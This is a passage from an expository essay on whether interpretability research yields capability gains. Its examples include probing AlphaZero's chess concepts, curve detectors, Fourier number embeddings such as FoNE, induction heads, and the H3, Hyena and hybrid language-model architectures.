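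The last term pushes most of the weights to zero. This keeps the probe simple, so that a good result reflects the network's computation much more than the probe's. The researchers then scored each probe on new positions with $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on the raw input, on the untrained network and with random labels.

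Over a million training steps, many of the concepts were hard to read from the network until about step 32,000, and then rapidly became easier. In the longer first version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe using activations from the tenth of the network's 20 layers predicted Stockfish's overall score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 by step 64,000. A second training run gave similar results.

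The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of a position from human concepts. Material began to matter early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight from about training step 32,000. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, such as nine points for a queen, although nobody had given the network those values.

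Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied games between different stages of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought AlphaZero had mainly improved its grasp of material between steps 16,000 and 32,000, and of king safety between 32,000 and 64,000. His account fits the probe results fairly well.

Some of what AlphaZero learned varied between training runs. Over four runs, it settled on two different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, with a strong preference each time. Strong players now consider the two replies about equally good. Some of what researchers learn from one trained network may therefore be an accident of that training run.

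### What a probe can't establish

Finding a concept with a probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move, and McGrath and colleagues say their method detects correlation, not causation. The network may only represent something that tends to accompany the concept, and a probe's success on new positions wouldn't rule this out.

The natural remedy is to change the concept and see what the network does, but that is difficult in chess. If an attacked queen also shields its king, for example, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so researchers can't change one concept without changing the other. Altering the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it works.

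A failed probe doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept, either. The network may store the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read, or spread it over so many activations that the penalty on the probe's weights keeps the probe from finding it. Failures are even harder to interpret when a concept mixes fact with opinion. Stockfish's threats score depends on both the number of threats and the importance Stockfish gives them, so a probe that predicts the score poorly may show only that AlphaZero weighs threats differently.

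The errors were sometimes informative, though. Among the probe's worst predictions of Stockfish's score, the researchers found 12 positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Their explanation is that Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for half-finished exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network needs to look ahead a little by itself. People studying only AlphaZero's moves could have missed this finding about how it works.

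The method's main limitation is that it can only find concepts somebody has already written down. Many probes stopped improving halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers do things the researchers had no labels for.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find those unlabelled concepts. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. To find it, they looked for the vector $v$ with the smallest total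 size that satisfied

$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad\text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along a rejected one. Turning the inequality round finds concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

This produced a great many candidates, so the researchers applied two filters.

The **teachability** test used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version in positions showing the concept. This earlier version was trained on some of these positions and tested on others. A useful concept should help it more than the same amount of practice on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

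They tested each remaining concept for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of them, leaving about 17 or 18 of every thousand original candidates.

The novelty filter is a rough guide to what grandmasters know, because it measures what appears in human games when AlphaZero's network processes them. Grandmasters may understand an idea well but seldom get the chance to play it.

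Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint). Each chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally chose moves in new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

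| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. On piece values alone, White gives up nine points for six, so a simple evaluation would need an accurate term for king safety to judge the sacrifice correctly. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of the four new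 ones afterwards.

The results are encouraging, but they come from only four people and about a hundred answers. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation and scores change by whole puzzles, the proportions they report imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so it probably isn't due to chance.

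A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves, rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think experienced players are less prone to it because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before taking the same test would have helped settle the question. Kramnik had also worked on the earlier AlphaZero study, so he was already familiar with AlphaZero's style of play.

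### Whether the knowledge went back into an engine

In these two studies, knowledge went from the network to people. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes without changing AlphaZero's parameters, and Schut and colleagues taught its ideas to grandmasters. The chess programmers of the 1990s instead put human knowledge into a program that would have played differently without it. Sutton's warning applies to rules like theirs, not to whether a grandmaster can learn a new sacrifice from AlphaZero. The new ideas that Schut and colleagues taught came from an engine with no human strategy in it.

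Neither study produced an engine stronger than AlphaZero, but Schut and colleagues came close to the subject in two experiments.

The first tested whether their vectors affected AlphaZero's choices. They added a small amount of the vector for a human strategic theme to the network's activations and gave it puzzles on that theme. The network solved more of them, and the most accurate vectors helped most. This is better evidence that a concept influences play than a probe can provide. But the researchers already knew the theme of each puzzle, whereas an engine in a real game would first have to identify which concept to strengthen.

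The second was the teachability test, in which the weaker version of AlphaZero learned from a small, well-chosen set of positions. After 50 passes through them, it matched the final AlphaZero on a concept's test positions as often as a network trained by ordinary self-play did after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps. That suggests a way to make training more efficient, which would count as capability spillover. However, the method needs a stronger network to supply the right answers, and the researchers measured agreement on the chosen concepts rather than overall playing strength. They did not show that insight can improve the strongest network.

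Stockfish's threat inputs probably did not come from research on AlphaZero, although McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero computes threats in its early layers. Threats are a basic idea in chess, and Stockfish's old evaluation already had a term for them.

Stockfish 14, released in 2021, did become stronger by learning from an AlphaZero-style network, Leela Chess Zero. Its developers worked with the Leela team and trained Stockfish's network partly on positions that Leela had evaluated. They credit this as one of two major steps behind the release's more accurate evaluation. The training used Leela's scores and didn't require anyone to know which concepts Leela had learned.

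This is weak evidence that insight into chess networks has little to offer engine builders. The teams in both AlphaZero studies were trying to understand the network or to teach people, not to build a better player. Engine developers also had an easier option, since they could copy a stronger network's judgments without understanding them. That option doesn't help whoever is building the strongest network, because they have no stronger one to copy.

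## Mechanisms found in trained networks and then written in by hand

Some researchers, unlike Stockfish's developers, have worked out how a trained network performs a task and then written that mechanism into a network by hand. Sutton's warning fits this use of an insight better than it fits the other three.

### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Nobody designed it to detect curves, but training produced ten neurons that do, each responding to curves facing a particular way. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds these neurons. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect meaningful things, though most accepted that the first layer of an image network often detects edges. The team's earlier article, *Curve Detectors*, presents curves as a modest step beyond edges, with the practical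 advantage that test images are easy to generate.

The network detects curves in stages. Its first layer contains Gabor filters, small striped patterns that each respond to edges at one angle. The next layers combine these into rough line detectors, and then into better line detectors and detectors for short curves. A curve neuron adds up the signals from the detectors whose angles follow its arc. For an arch, these detect a line rising on the left, a level line at the top and a line falling on the right.

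This circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, and so are many of the neurons that feed into them. Anyone who understands one orientation mostly understands the others, so there is about 50 times less to explain.

To check the explanation, team member Chris Olah rebuilt the detectors without looking at the original weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he calls this a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does. He wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The team then showed the original and handmade detectors the same artificial curves of varying radius and orientation, and the two sets responded similarly.

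The philosopher Marcin Rabiza takes the success of the hand-written copy as a sign that the researchers had analysed the circuit correctly, and uses it as a model of good explanation (Rabiza (2024), *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*). That seems right, with two qualifications. First, a working copy shows that the mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, but two different sets of weights could respond alike to simple test curves, so the claim that InceptionV1 works this way also depends on tracing its connections. Second, the copy Olah wrote contained only what the team understood, and it was less robust than the original to the colours and textures common in photographs.

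The experiment tested an explanation but did not produce a better image classifier. Freezing these handmade detectors into a new network would make it worse at detecting curves than training would. The hand-designed features of early computer vision had roughly the same problem.

A designer can also build the general form of a pattern into a network and leave the details to training. Small patches of photographs mostly show edges and lines at various angles. Turning a patch by 180 degrees leaves a line unchanged but swaps the dark and light sides of an edge, so together these patches form a closed surface with a twist in it, called a Klein bottle. The filters of trained image networks tend to lie on part of the same surface.

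*Improving CNNs with Klein Networks* describes convolutional networks with this shape built in. They learned faster than a standard network and generalised better, for instance from clean images of handwritten digits to noisy ones. But the images came from MNIST, a small collection that ordinary networks handle easily. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge can bring early gains, such as faster learning on a small problem, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage would last in a large model.

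### How a small network learned to add

Arithmetic is a cleaner example because the correct answers are known exactly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a single-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. (Chan is the Lawrence Chan who cited the bitter lesson in the argument about publishing interpretability research.) Such networks first memorise their training examples and only much later, rather suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

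The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. The method is easier to follow modulo 10, where only the last digit of a sum matters. A full circle has 360 degrees, so each unit is worth 36 degrees. To add 7 and 8:

1. Turn each number into an angle. 7 becomes 252 degrees and 8 becomes 288 degrees.
2. Add the angles. The total is 540 degrees, which is one full circle and 180 degrees more.
3. Turn the result back into a number. 180 divided by 36 is 5, the last digit of 15.

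The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them using the ordinary rule for the cosine of a sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 252 and 288 degrees, this is $(-0.31)(0.31)-(-0.95)(-0.95)$, or $-1$ allowing for rounding. The matching rule for the sine gives 0. The point $(-1, 0)$ lies at 180 degrees, which is the sum of the two angles minus a full turn.

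To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where $w$ is the angle per unit. In the example, 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, and 0 scores $-1$. Modulo 113, one unit is only about 3.2 degrees, so the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. The network therefore uses several circles at once, each with a different angle per unit. Neighbours that nearly coincide on one circle are far apart on another, and only the right answer gets the top score on all of them.

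Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting particular speeds from the network's computation. Performance collapsed when they deleted the speeds the network relied on, but not when they deleted others. Their analysis also explained the sudden improvement in test performance, which came once training had removed the memorised answers. The angle mechanism had been growing gradually before then, while the network still answered from memory.

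### Number angles in language models

Large language models also use angles to add, although nobody trained them specifically for addition. A model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues, examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520 in models such as GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into regular waves, and found that a few waves accounted for most of the pattern. A wave that repeats every ten numbers is equivalent to an angle that completes a circle every ten numbers.

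When the models add, their MLP layers mainly use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, and their attention layers mainly use fast waves to find remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. For 358 + 267, the slow waves might put the answer near 620, and the fast waves might determine that it ends in 5.

The team also trained models on addition from scratch, and these were less accurate than models that had first learned from ordinary text. Giving a new model only the pre-trained number embeddings fixed this. The embeddings contained something useful that training on sums alone hadn't produced, and the researchers could transfer it by copying the embeddings, whether or not they understood them.

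*Convergent Evolution* (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how several kinds of language model represent numbers, including transformers, LSTMs and simple word embeddings. This suggests that the waves are not an accident of one training run, as AlphaZero's preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez may have been. But the same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people often write round numbers, so the waves partly reflect human habits.

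The paper also proves that a wave in the embeddings isn't necessarily usable. Suppose the numbers are grouped by last digit. A simple classifier can separate the ten groups if the embeddings within each group vary little. If they vary a lot, the groups overlap and the classifier does hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing, even though the spike in the Fourier transform is just as strong. The groups were separable in some models but not in others. A designer who copied a pattern because it looked striking in a graph could therefore copy something the original network couldn't use.

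### FoNE

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) then built the angles into number embeddings in *FoNE* (Fourier Number Embedding). The method addresses a problem with how ordinary language models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3, for example, has one token for each number from 0 to 999 and cuts longer numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left. The units digit is therefore a token of its own in 1234 but the end of a longer token in 567. A model has to learn to line up these pieces before it can add them.

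FoNE gives every number a single token, however many digits it has, and computes the embedding from a fixed formula. Each digit gets a cosine and a sine, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sum 358 + 267 then looks like this:

| Period | 358 | 267 | Sum of the angles | Reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 288° | 252° | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 208.8° | 241.2° | 450°, or 90° | 25 |
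| 1,000 | 128.88° | 96.12° | 225° | 625 |

The angles need no separate carrying step, because the angle for period 100 already includes the units. The angle in the last row gives the whole answer, but one unit changes that angle by only 0.36 degrees, so a small error would turn 625 into 626. The shorter periods determine the last digits, because one unit changes their angles by much more.

FoNE needed 1/64 as much training data as the two usual methods to reach 99% accuracy in adding six-digit decimals, according to the version of the paper published in 2026. One of those methods splits text into common chunks and used three times as many tokens per number as FoNE, while the other splits it into single digits and used six times as many. FoNE was also the only method to get every one of more than 100,000 test examples right across the arithmetic tasks.

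Angles suit multiplication less well than addition. To find the last digit of 7 × 8, a network has to turn by 252 degrees, the angle for 7, eight times. That gives 2,016 degrees, which is equivalent to 216 degrees, the angle for 6. The network can't do this by adding two angles, because it first has to recover the 8 as a count.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) sets out requirements for encoding a number as one token and concludes that FoNE doesn't meet all of them, though its embeddings keep a constant size and turn addition into a simple operation. It also rejects xVal, an earlier method that multiplies one learned list of numbers by the value to be represented. The paper instead proposes BitTokens, which uses the binary format in which computers store decimals. So at least one research team thinks that a format engineers designed before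 large language models existed is a better starting point than the one language models learned.

### Adoption, and the calculator

The strongest models don't appear to use FoNE. The conference version of *Efficient numeracy* reports that frontier models still split single numbers into several tokens, which FoNE is designed to avoid. Some experiments have used similar encoders. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), for instance, encodes numbers for a language model as waves with periods from a thousandth to a trillion, plus separate signals for a number's size and sign.

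Adoption has probably been slow partly because many numerals in ordinary text aren't quantities. Version 3.10 of a program is different from version 3.1, and a telephone number may begin with a zero that matters. An encoder that takes in only a numeral's value would erase these differences. The assumption that numerals are quantities holds in a test of addition but fails fairly often elsewhere.

Another reason is that a model can call a calculator. It writes out the sum or a short program, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the result. The answer is exact however long the numbers are, and nobody has to change the network. A calculator contains much human knowledge about arithmetic, but it stays outside the network, so it does little to limit what the network can learn. Developers can give the same model a search engine or a chess engine in the same way, so calling tools is a much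 more general method than any special treatment of numbers.

*Efficient numeracy* objects that relying on outside tools weakens a model's own representation of numbers, and that working through sums in writing uses so many tokens that it limits how long a problem the model can solve. The first objection matters most when nobody has asked for a calculation. A model that reads a page of blood test results should notice that one value is ten times too high, and a calculator can't help until the model suspects that something is wrong. For exact arithmetic, though, a calculator is hard to improve on, and an embedding that makes a network better at adding six-digit numbers gives it an ability it could already get by using one.

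### Bushnaq's test: rewriting a network in ordinary code

So far, the gains from writing in a discovered mechanism have been small and specialised. Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher, thinks this is because interpretability researchers still understand so little. By his standard, good interpretability would let them work out how a network like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chooses its moves, and then replace the network with a program written by hand in C. He expects a tool that could do this to bring large capability gains. Current tools can't, so he thinks they do little for either capabilities or alignment.

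Bushnaq, like some others, expects safety benefit and capability spillover to rise together. Physicists couldn't have split quantum mechanics into a part for reactors and a part for bombs, and he doubts that anyone can split the theory of neural networks into a part for safety and a part for capabilities. He adds that people may find out which insights mattered only years after publishing them.

The curve detectors and the addition network both pass Bushnaq's test on a small scale. A Python program reproduced the first, and a programmer can replace the second with a single line, `(a + b) % 113`. Neither program brought a capability gain, but that is poor evidence against Bushnaq, because people already knew how to write programs that find curves or add numbers. Nobody knows how to write a Go program as strong as AlphaGo without machine learning. Extracting such a program from AlphaGo's network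 would give people knowledge they don't have, and the program might run on far less computation.

They do show how far away his standard is. In his slides, Olah estimated that after systematic study his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and he wrote that no one yet understood any non-trivial network. The rebuilt circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and a model with 70 billion has 1.4 million times as many. If networks are as complex as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, the C program would be about as long and as hard to understand as the network itself.

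If somebody did manage to write a C version of AlphaGo, Sutton's history suggests that it would soon fall behind trained networks, which would keep improving, much as Stockfish's hand-written evaluation did. That is a good reason not to expect much from the program itself. It doesn't address Bushnaq's larger worry that anyone able to write the program would also know a great deal about how networks organise what they learn, and could use that knowledge to design better networks, not only for Go.

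FoNE bears on Bushnaq's claim that weak understanding brings almost no gains. Its designers knew that number embeddings contain waves, which is far less than understanding a whole network, but it was enough to cut the data needed for one task by a factor of 64. The gain was confined to arithmetic, though, and it came only after researchers set out to design a better embedding and tested it. Critics of Bushnaq's view make a similar point about interpretability in general. They argue that improving models is hard, that many people are already trying, and that those who aren't trying seldom do it by accident. This is somewhat reassuring about any single discovery, but much less so once the discovery is published, since anyone can then try to use it.

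### Whose discovery is it?

These mechanisms were learned in training and people only copied them, unlike the phonemes that speech researchers took from human theory. If copying learned knowledge always went against the bitter lesson, so would starting a new model from an old one's pre-trained embeddings, a routine step that involves no human theory.

Understanding the learned embeddings, instead of copying them directly, allowed FoNE to cover more numbers. The embeddings that Zhou and colleagues studied in 2024 stop at 520, because they covered only numbers with their own token. Someone who has seen that the embeddings follow a formula can apply it to numbers of any length, including ones that never appeared in training. But this step went beyond what the network had discovered. The designers chose to use periods of 1,000 and a million and to make every number one token, though nothing in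 GPT-2 showed that they should.

These decisions can cause problems later. FoNE's periods are powers of ten, which suit decimal sums but not days of the week. Finding the weekday 100 days after a Monday requires the remainder on dividing by 7, and a network given only decimal angles has to work out the number before it can divide. Hwang, Bae and Lee, in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, propose giving each integer an angle for each prime in a set that includes 7. The network can then do modular arithmetic by choosing the right angle "rather than discovering algebraic structure from scratch". Sutton would want the network to discover that structure itself, and the more remainders the designers supply, the less training pushes the network to learn how to find one they left out.

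FoNE reduces the amount of training data a model needs, but this advantage would probably shrink with scale. A large model trained on a lot of text already learns useful number waves by itself, and computers can easily generate addition problems. The saving in tokens wouldn't shrink, because processing one token instead of six takes less computation in a model of any size. To settle the question, researchers would have to train a general-purpose model with and without FoNE at several sizes, and also measure how well it handles version numbers and telephone numbers.

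The way designers add a mechanism also affects how much harm it can do. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* describes two interfaces for its number encoder. One replaces the embedding of a special number token, so the model gets the designers' representation of the number instead of its own. The other keeps the ordinary text tokens and adds the encoder's output to them, so a model that has learned something better can give the added signal little weight. The text tokens also preserve details such as the final zero in a version number.

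## Induction heads and the language models designed around them

H3, the language model that made capability spillover a concrete worry in 2023, grew out of a discovery about attention heads. Its designers used the discovery to find out what a kind of network that needs less compute couldn't do, and then changed that network until it could. FoNE's designers, by contrast, copied the number angles mechanism directly from a trained network.

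### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a text by repeating what followed the current token the last time it occurred. Suppose a transformer has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. Two attention heads in different layers do the work:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the one after it. The position of "sat" now carries a record that "cat" came just before.
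2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "cat", and compares it with keys formed from those records. The best match is the position of "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" from that position, which makes "sat" a more likely prediction.

If the text does continue with "sat", the same steps then favour "on", and so on through the phrase.

A head that only looked for a matching token would find the earlier "cat", but the induction head needs the word after it. It can find that word only by reading the records the previous-token head has already written into the residual stream, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head. The procedure also works on random sequences of tokens that never appeared in training, so it isn't a memorised table of common phrases.

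### Evidence that induction heads matter

Large language models can pick up a task or pattern from their prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads produce most of it. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and followed 34 transformers through training.

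Models with more than one layer improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The gap between the two positions grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of loss, and a gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at one position as at the other. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys" after it had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

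Correlation does not establish causation, so the team also intervened on the models. They altered some transformers so that each position's key was a blend of its own key and the previous position's, in trainable proportions. This "smeared key" performs the function of the previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models, which ordinarily show little in-context learning, acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The team also deleted individual heads from trained models and found that induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models.

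The evidence is weaker for large models. The team didn't delete heads from its full-scale models and had only 15 snapshots of their training, and both changes might have come from some third development, such as the network first learning to combine layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence somewhat. It reports the effect of silencing all the induction heads in three language models that had to predict artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Silencing the same number of other heads had little effect. These are still small models, and the task suits induction heads well.

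The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in the largest models therefore remains a hypothesis. H3's design depends only on the weaker claim that a good language model must be able to recall what followed an earlier token.

### State space models and H3

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the cost grows with the square of the length. A state space model (SSM) instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. For each new input $u_i$, it updates the summary $x$ and produces an output $y$:

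$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Training sets the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. During training, the fast Fourier transform computes the outputs for a text of $n$ tokens in roughly $n \log n$ steps instead of $n^2$. For 100,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1.7 million steps instead of 10 billion. Generating text also takes less memory, since the model needs only its current summary, while a transformer stores a key and a value for every token so far. However, a summary of fixed size has to lose some information about the text.

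By 2022, SSMs did well on audio but predicted text worse than transformers. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They cited Olsson and colleagues, who had argued that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning. In the induction head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

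| Design | Accuracy on the induction head task | Accuracy on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues examined the failures of two existing SSMs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, the second of which was designed specifically for language. They concluded that SSMs could not remember the token that comes after a particular event or compare tokens across a text.

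They built the H3 layer to supply both. Like attention, it computes a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$ from each token. It then passes them through two SSMs, with entry-by-entry multiplications ($\odot$) in between:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{long}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The shift SSM holds the last few tokens, and the long SSM can carry information to the end of the text. When the layer processes "2" in the example above, the shift SSM still holds the key for "a". The layer multiplies that key by the value of "2" to link them, and the long SSM stores the result. At the final "a", the layer multiplies the long SSM's output by the query, which lets through what was stored under "a" and blocks the rest.

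The improvement carried over to real text. Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on web pages and compared their perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. H3 scored 21.0, much better than Gated State Spaces (24.0) and close to a transformer (20.6).

A hybrid with two attention layers and ten H3 layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers scored 19.8, even though Gated State Spaces had done little better than guessing on the induction task. At this size, two attention layers made up for almost everything that the SSM layers couldn't do. This weakens the claim that insight into induction heads produced the winning model, because the insight improved the score by three points in a model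 without attention but by only 0.2 in the hybrid that beat the transformer.

Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, another group's transformer of the same size, also trained on the Pile. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. Training H3 quickly also depended on a new algorithm for running SSMs on graphics processors, which did not draw on interpretability.

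### What the designers put into the model

H3 combines two SSMs using multiplications. Nothing in the layer is specific to words or grammar, and its designers found that it also worked well on data other than text. The layer doesn't encode domain knowledge in Sutton's sense, because comparing the current input with stored earlier input is as useful for reading a table of measurements as for reading a novel.

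The insight mainly helped with diagnosis. Because the team knew that transformers rely on recalling earlier tokens, they tested SSMs for that ability and found which ones lacked it. The tests didn't determine the fix, which Fu and colleagues describe as loosely inspired by linear attention, an older method that replaces attention's pairwise comparisons with a running sum.

The repair does resemble part of the discovered mechanism. When the shift SSM lines up each value with the previous token's key, it acts as a previous-token head, much like the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues gave their one-layer models. So H3's designers also wrote in a mechanism to some extent, but they supplied only its general form, and training determines what the layer stores and when it retrieves it. The tightest constraint on the model is the fixed-size summary, which comes from the SSM and not from the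 insight. The added multiplications let the model do more within that limit.

### Hyena, and small tests as predictors

Several of the same researchers soon generalised H3. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hyena, in which a layer alternates long convolutions with multiplications for any number of rounds, and H3 corresponds to two rounds. Each convolution covers the whole text, and a small network learns its shape. For its tests, the team made harder versions of tasks from interpretability work on transformers, including Olsson and colleagues' research.

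H3 had solved associative recall on sequences of 20 tokens, but on sequences of 131,000 tokens it scored 0.6%, while Hyena scored 97.2%. On the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters nearly matched a transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, and took about 18% less computation to train. An image network also classified photographs as accurately with Hyena as with attention, which supports the view that these operations aren't specific to language.

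Small tests are most valuable if they predict how a design will perform at scale, since training large models to compare designs is slow and expensive. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, investigated this with six artificial tasks:

- recalling values that belong to given keys;
- the same when keys and values are several tokens long;
- the same with irrelevant tokens mixed in;
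- copying selected tokens in order;
- compressing a sequence into a single token;
- memorising fixed facts from the training data.

The compression task was based on another interpretability finding, that early layers often gather information from several tokens into one. The team scored 21 small designs on the tasks, with each test taking minutes, then trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters on the Pile.

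Designs that scored better on the small tasks generally had lower perplexity for the same amount of training computation. The relation was clearest within one family of designs, such as Hyena and its improved versions, and noisier between families. That limits the method, because a designer most needs help when choosing between families. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity, probably because all the designs did about equally well on it. When the team trained models on individual bytes instead of the usual tokens, even the pure SSM and Hyena designs beat the transformer, so the ranking of designs may depend on how text is split.

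Mixed designs did best on the small tasks, and the best of the new designs cut perplexity by up to 20% at equal computation. In the Hyena hybrid, perplexity was lowest at every budget tested when about a quarter of the layers used attention.

A reply to Olah predicted this kind of help in 2019. The team still found good designs by trial and error, but insight into transformers let them run the trials with less compute.

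*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) again compared designs on associative recall. Transformers and Based, a later SSM design, solved the task completely. Mamba and DeltaNet, two more recent alternatives to attention, came close, while H3 and Hyena failed. Transformers and Based used induction, storing each association as they read the text, whereas the other SSMs seemed to work out the association only at the last position, in a single layer. Mamba therefore seems to have come close without using induction, the mechanism that inspired its design.

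Potts co-wrote that study, yet in his defence of interpretability he lists H3 and Based among the better SSMs that the discovery of induction heads made possible. The two positions are compatible, since H3 did improve on earlier SSMs, but it is a weak example of a lasting improvement.

### Mixed architectures in 2025 and 2026

None of the large open models described below uses H3 or Hyena layers, but combining a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation has become common. In most of these models, the layers that need less computation keep a fixed-size summary, as SSMs do, and the attention layers let the model look up individual earlier tokens. Sebastian Raschka's survey *Hybrid attention* gives the proportions of the two kinds of layer for several of these models, and Kimi K3's come from its model card.

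| Model | Cheaper layers | Attention layers | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 hybrid (2022, 125 million parameters) | 10 H3 | 2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-Next (80 billion) | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 25% |
| Kimi Linear | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 | 26% |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | 26% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 21% |
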